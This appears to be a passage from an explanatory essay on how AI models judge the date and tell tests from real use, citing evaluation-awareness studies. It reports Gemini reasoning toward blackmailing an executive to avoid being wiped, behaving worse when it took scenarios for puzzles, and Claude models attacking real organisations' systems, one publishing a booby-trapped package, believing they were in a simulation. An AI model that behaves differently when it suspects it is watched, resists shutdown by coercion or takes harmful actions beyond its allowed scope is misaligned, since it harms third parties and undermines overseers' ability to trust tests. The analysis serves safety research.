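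The sensible remedy is a better prior about the date. If developers release a model six months after its text ends, and people use it evenly over the next 18 months, the average conversation takes place 15 months after the cutoff. A model with this prior would not treat a late date as unusual. One commenter on the February post suggested telling models that their knowledge will one day be months out of date and that the news will be surprising. A model needs to allow for a year it has never read about, unlike Hume's Indian prince, who would not believe in frost.

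### Telling tests from real use

Models are sometimes right to suspect a test, and they are fairly good at recognizing one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. They then rated the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

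They scored the models by the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen piece of real use, where 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. An earlier study, by Joe Needham and others in 2025, used 1,000 records from 61 sources. Its best scores, according to Li and colleagues, were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts on a computer.

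Part of this skill may be recognition of style. In a separate experiment, six models each rated records of real use that the others had helped to produce. All six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model appeared in the record accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, although it had nothing to do with whether the record came from a test. The effect remained when the judging model rewrote the last few messages. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble what any one company's users type.

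The wording of the question mattered too. GPT-5.4 almost never described some programming and office tasks as tests when the researchers asked about the motivation behind them, but it answered "test" more than 89% of the time when they asked where the same records had come from. Both answers make sense, since a test can consist of realistic work and so resemble real use in some respects but not others.

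A model that scores 0.89 can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a model catches 80% of tests and wrongly flags 20% of real conversations, which corresponds to a score of roughly 0.88. If 1% of 10,000 conversations are tests, it will flag 80 of the 100 tests and 1,980 of the 9,900 real conversations, so about 96% of its flags will be wrong. The model could avoid most of these mistakes by accounting for how rare tests are, but it would then miss many tests.

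Building a test more carefully can't remove every clue that it is a test. The UK AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, to compare tests with real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion that comes from the environment from suspicion that comes from the task. Suspicion that comes from the task may be unavoidable, because people probably don't yet use models in many of the dangerous situations that testers care about.

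A model that recognises an invented situation still has to work out why somebody invented it. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* examines Gemini's reasoning in three sets of artificial scenarios, including one in which it can avoid being wiped by blackmailing an executive. In one run, the model listed the executive's affair, the strict deadline and the chief executive's ten-hour flight, and called this "a classic puzzle setup". It had applied the method for sorting a story's claims quite well, since every detail served the plot and so was probably made up, but it then concluded that the solution to the puzzle was blackmail.

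When Gemini thought a scenario was not real, its behaviour varied with what it took the scenario to be instead. It behaved unethically less often than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it saw a puzzle or a harmless simulation. The researchers have no direct evidence that the interpretation caused the behaviour.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' task was to find a secret hidden on another machine. Their instructions said that everything was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding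 between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

Three models were involved, and each dealt differently with the evidence that its targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. In all four of these runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped for that reason.
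- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model's reasoning had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It decided otherwise because it didn't recognise the authorities that certified its connections, which were genuine, and because the computers gave the year as 2026. When automated scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted characters.
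- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets. It then noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 made the same mistake about the date as Gemini, with worse results. Its other evidence was also weak. Test designers try to make their targets look real, so a realistic target is almost as likely in a simulation as on the internet. The unrelated cloud account was much better evidence, because a designer would have had little reason to invent it.

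This account is Anthropic's own, and the company warns against drawing firm conclusions about the models from three uncontrolled incidents. It says the models' belief was arguably reasonable given their instructions, but that Mythos 5 went too far in publishing the package, whatever it believed. The odds support that judgment, since a model that was 95% sure it was in a simulation would still have been taking a one-in-twenty chance of attacking strangers to finish an exercise.
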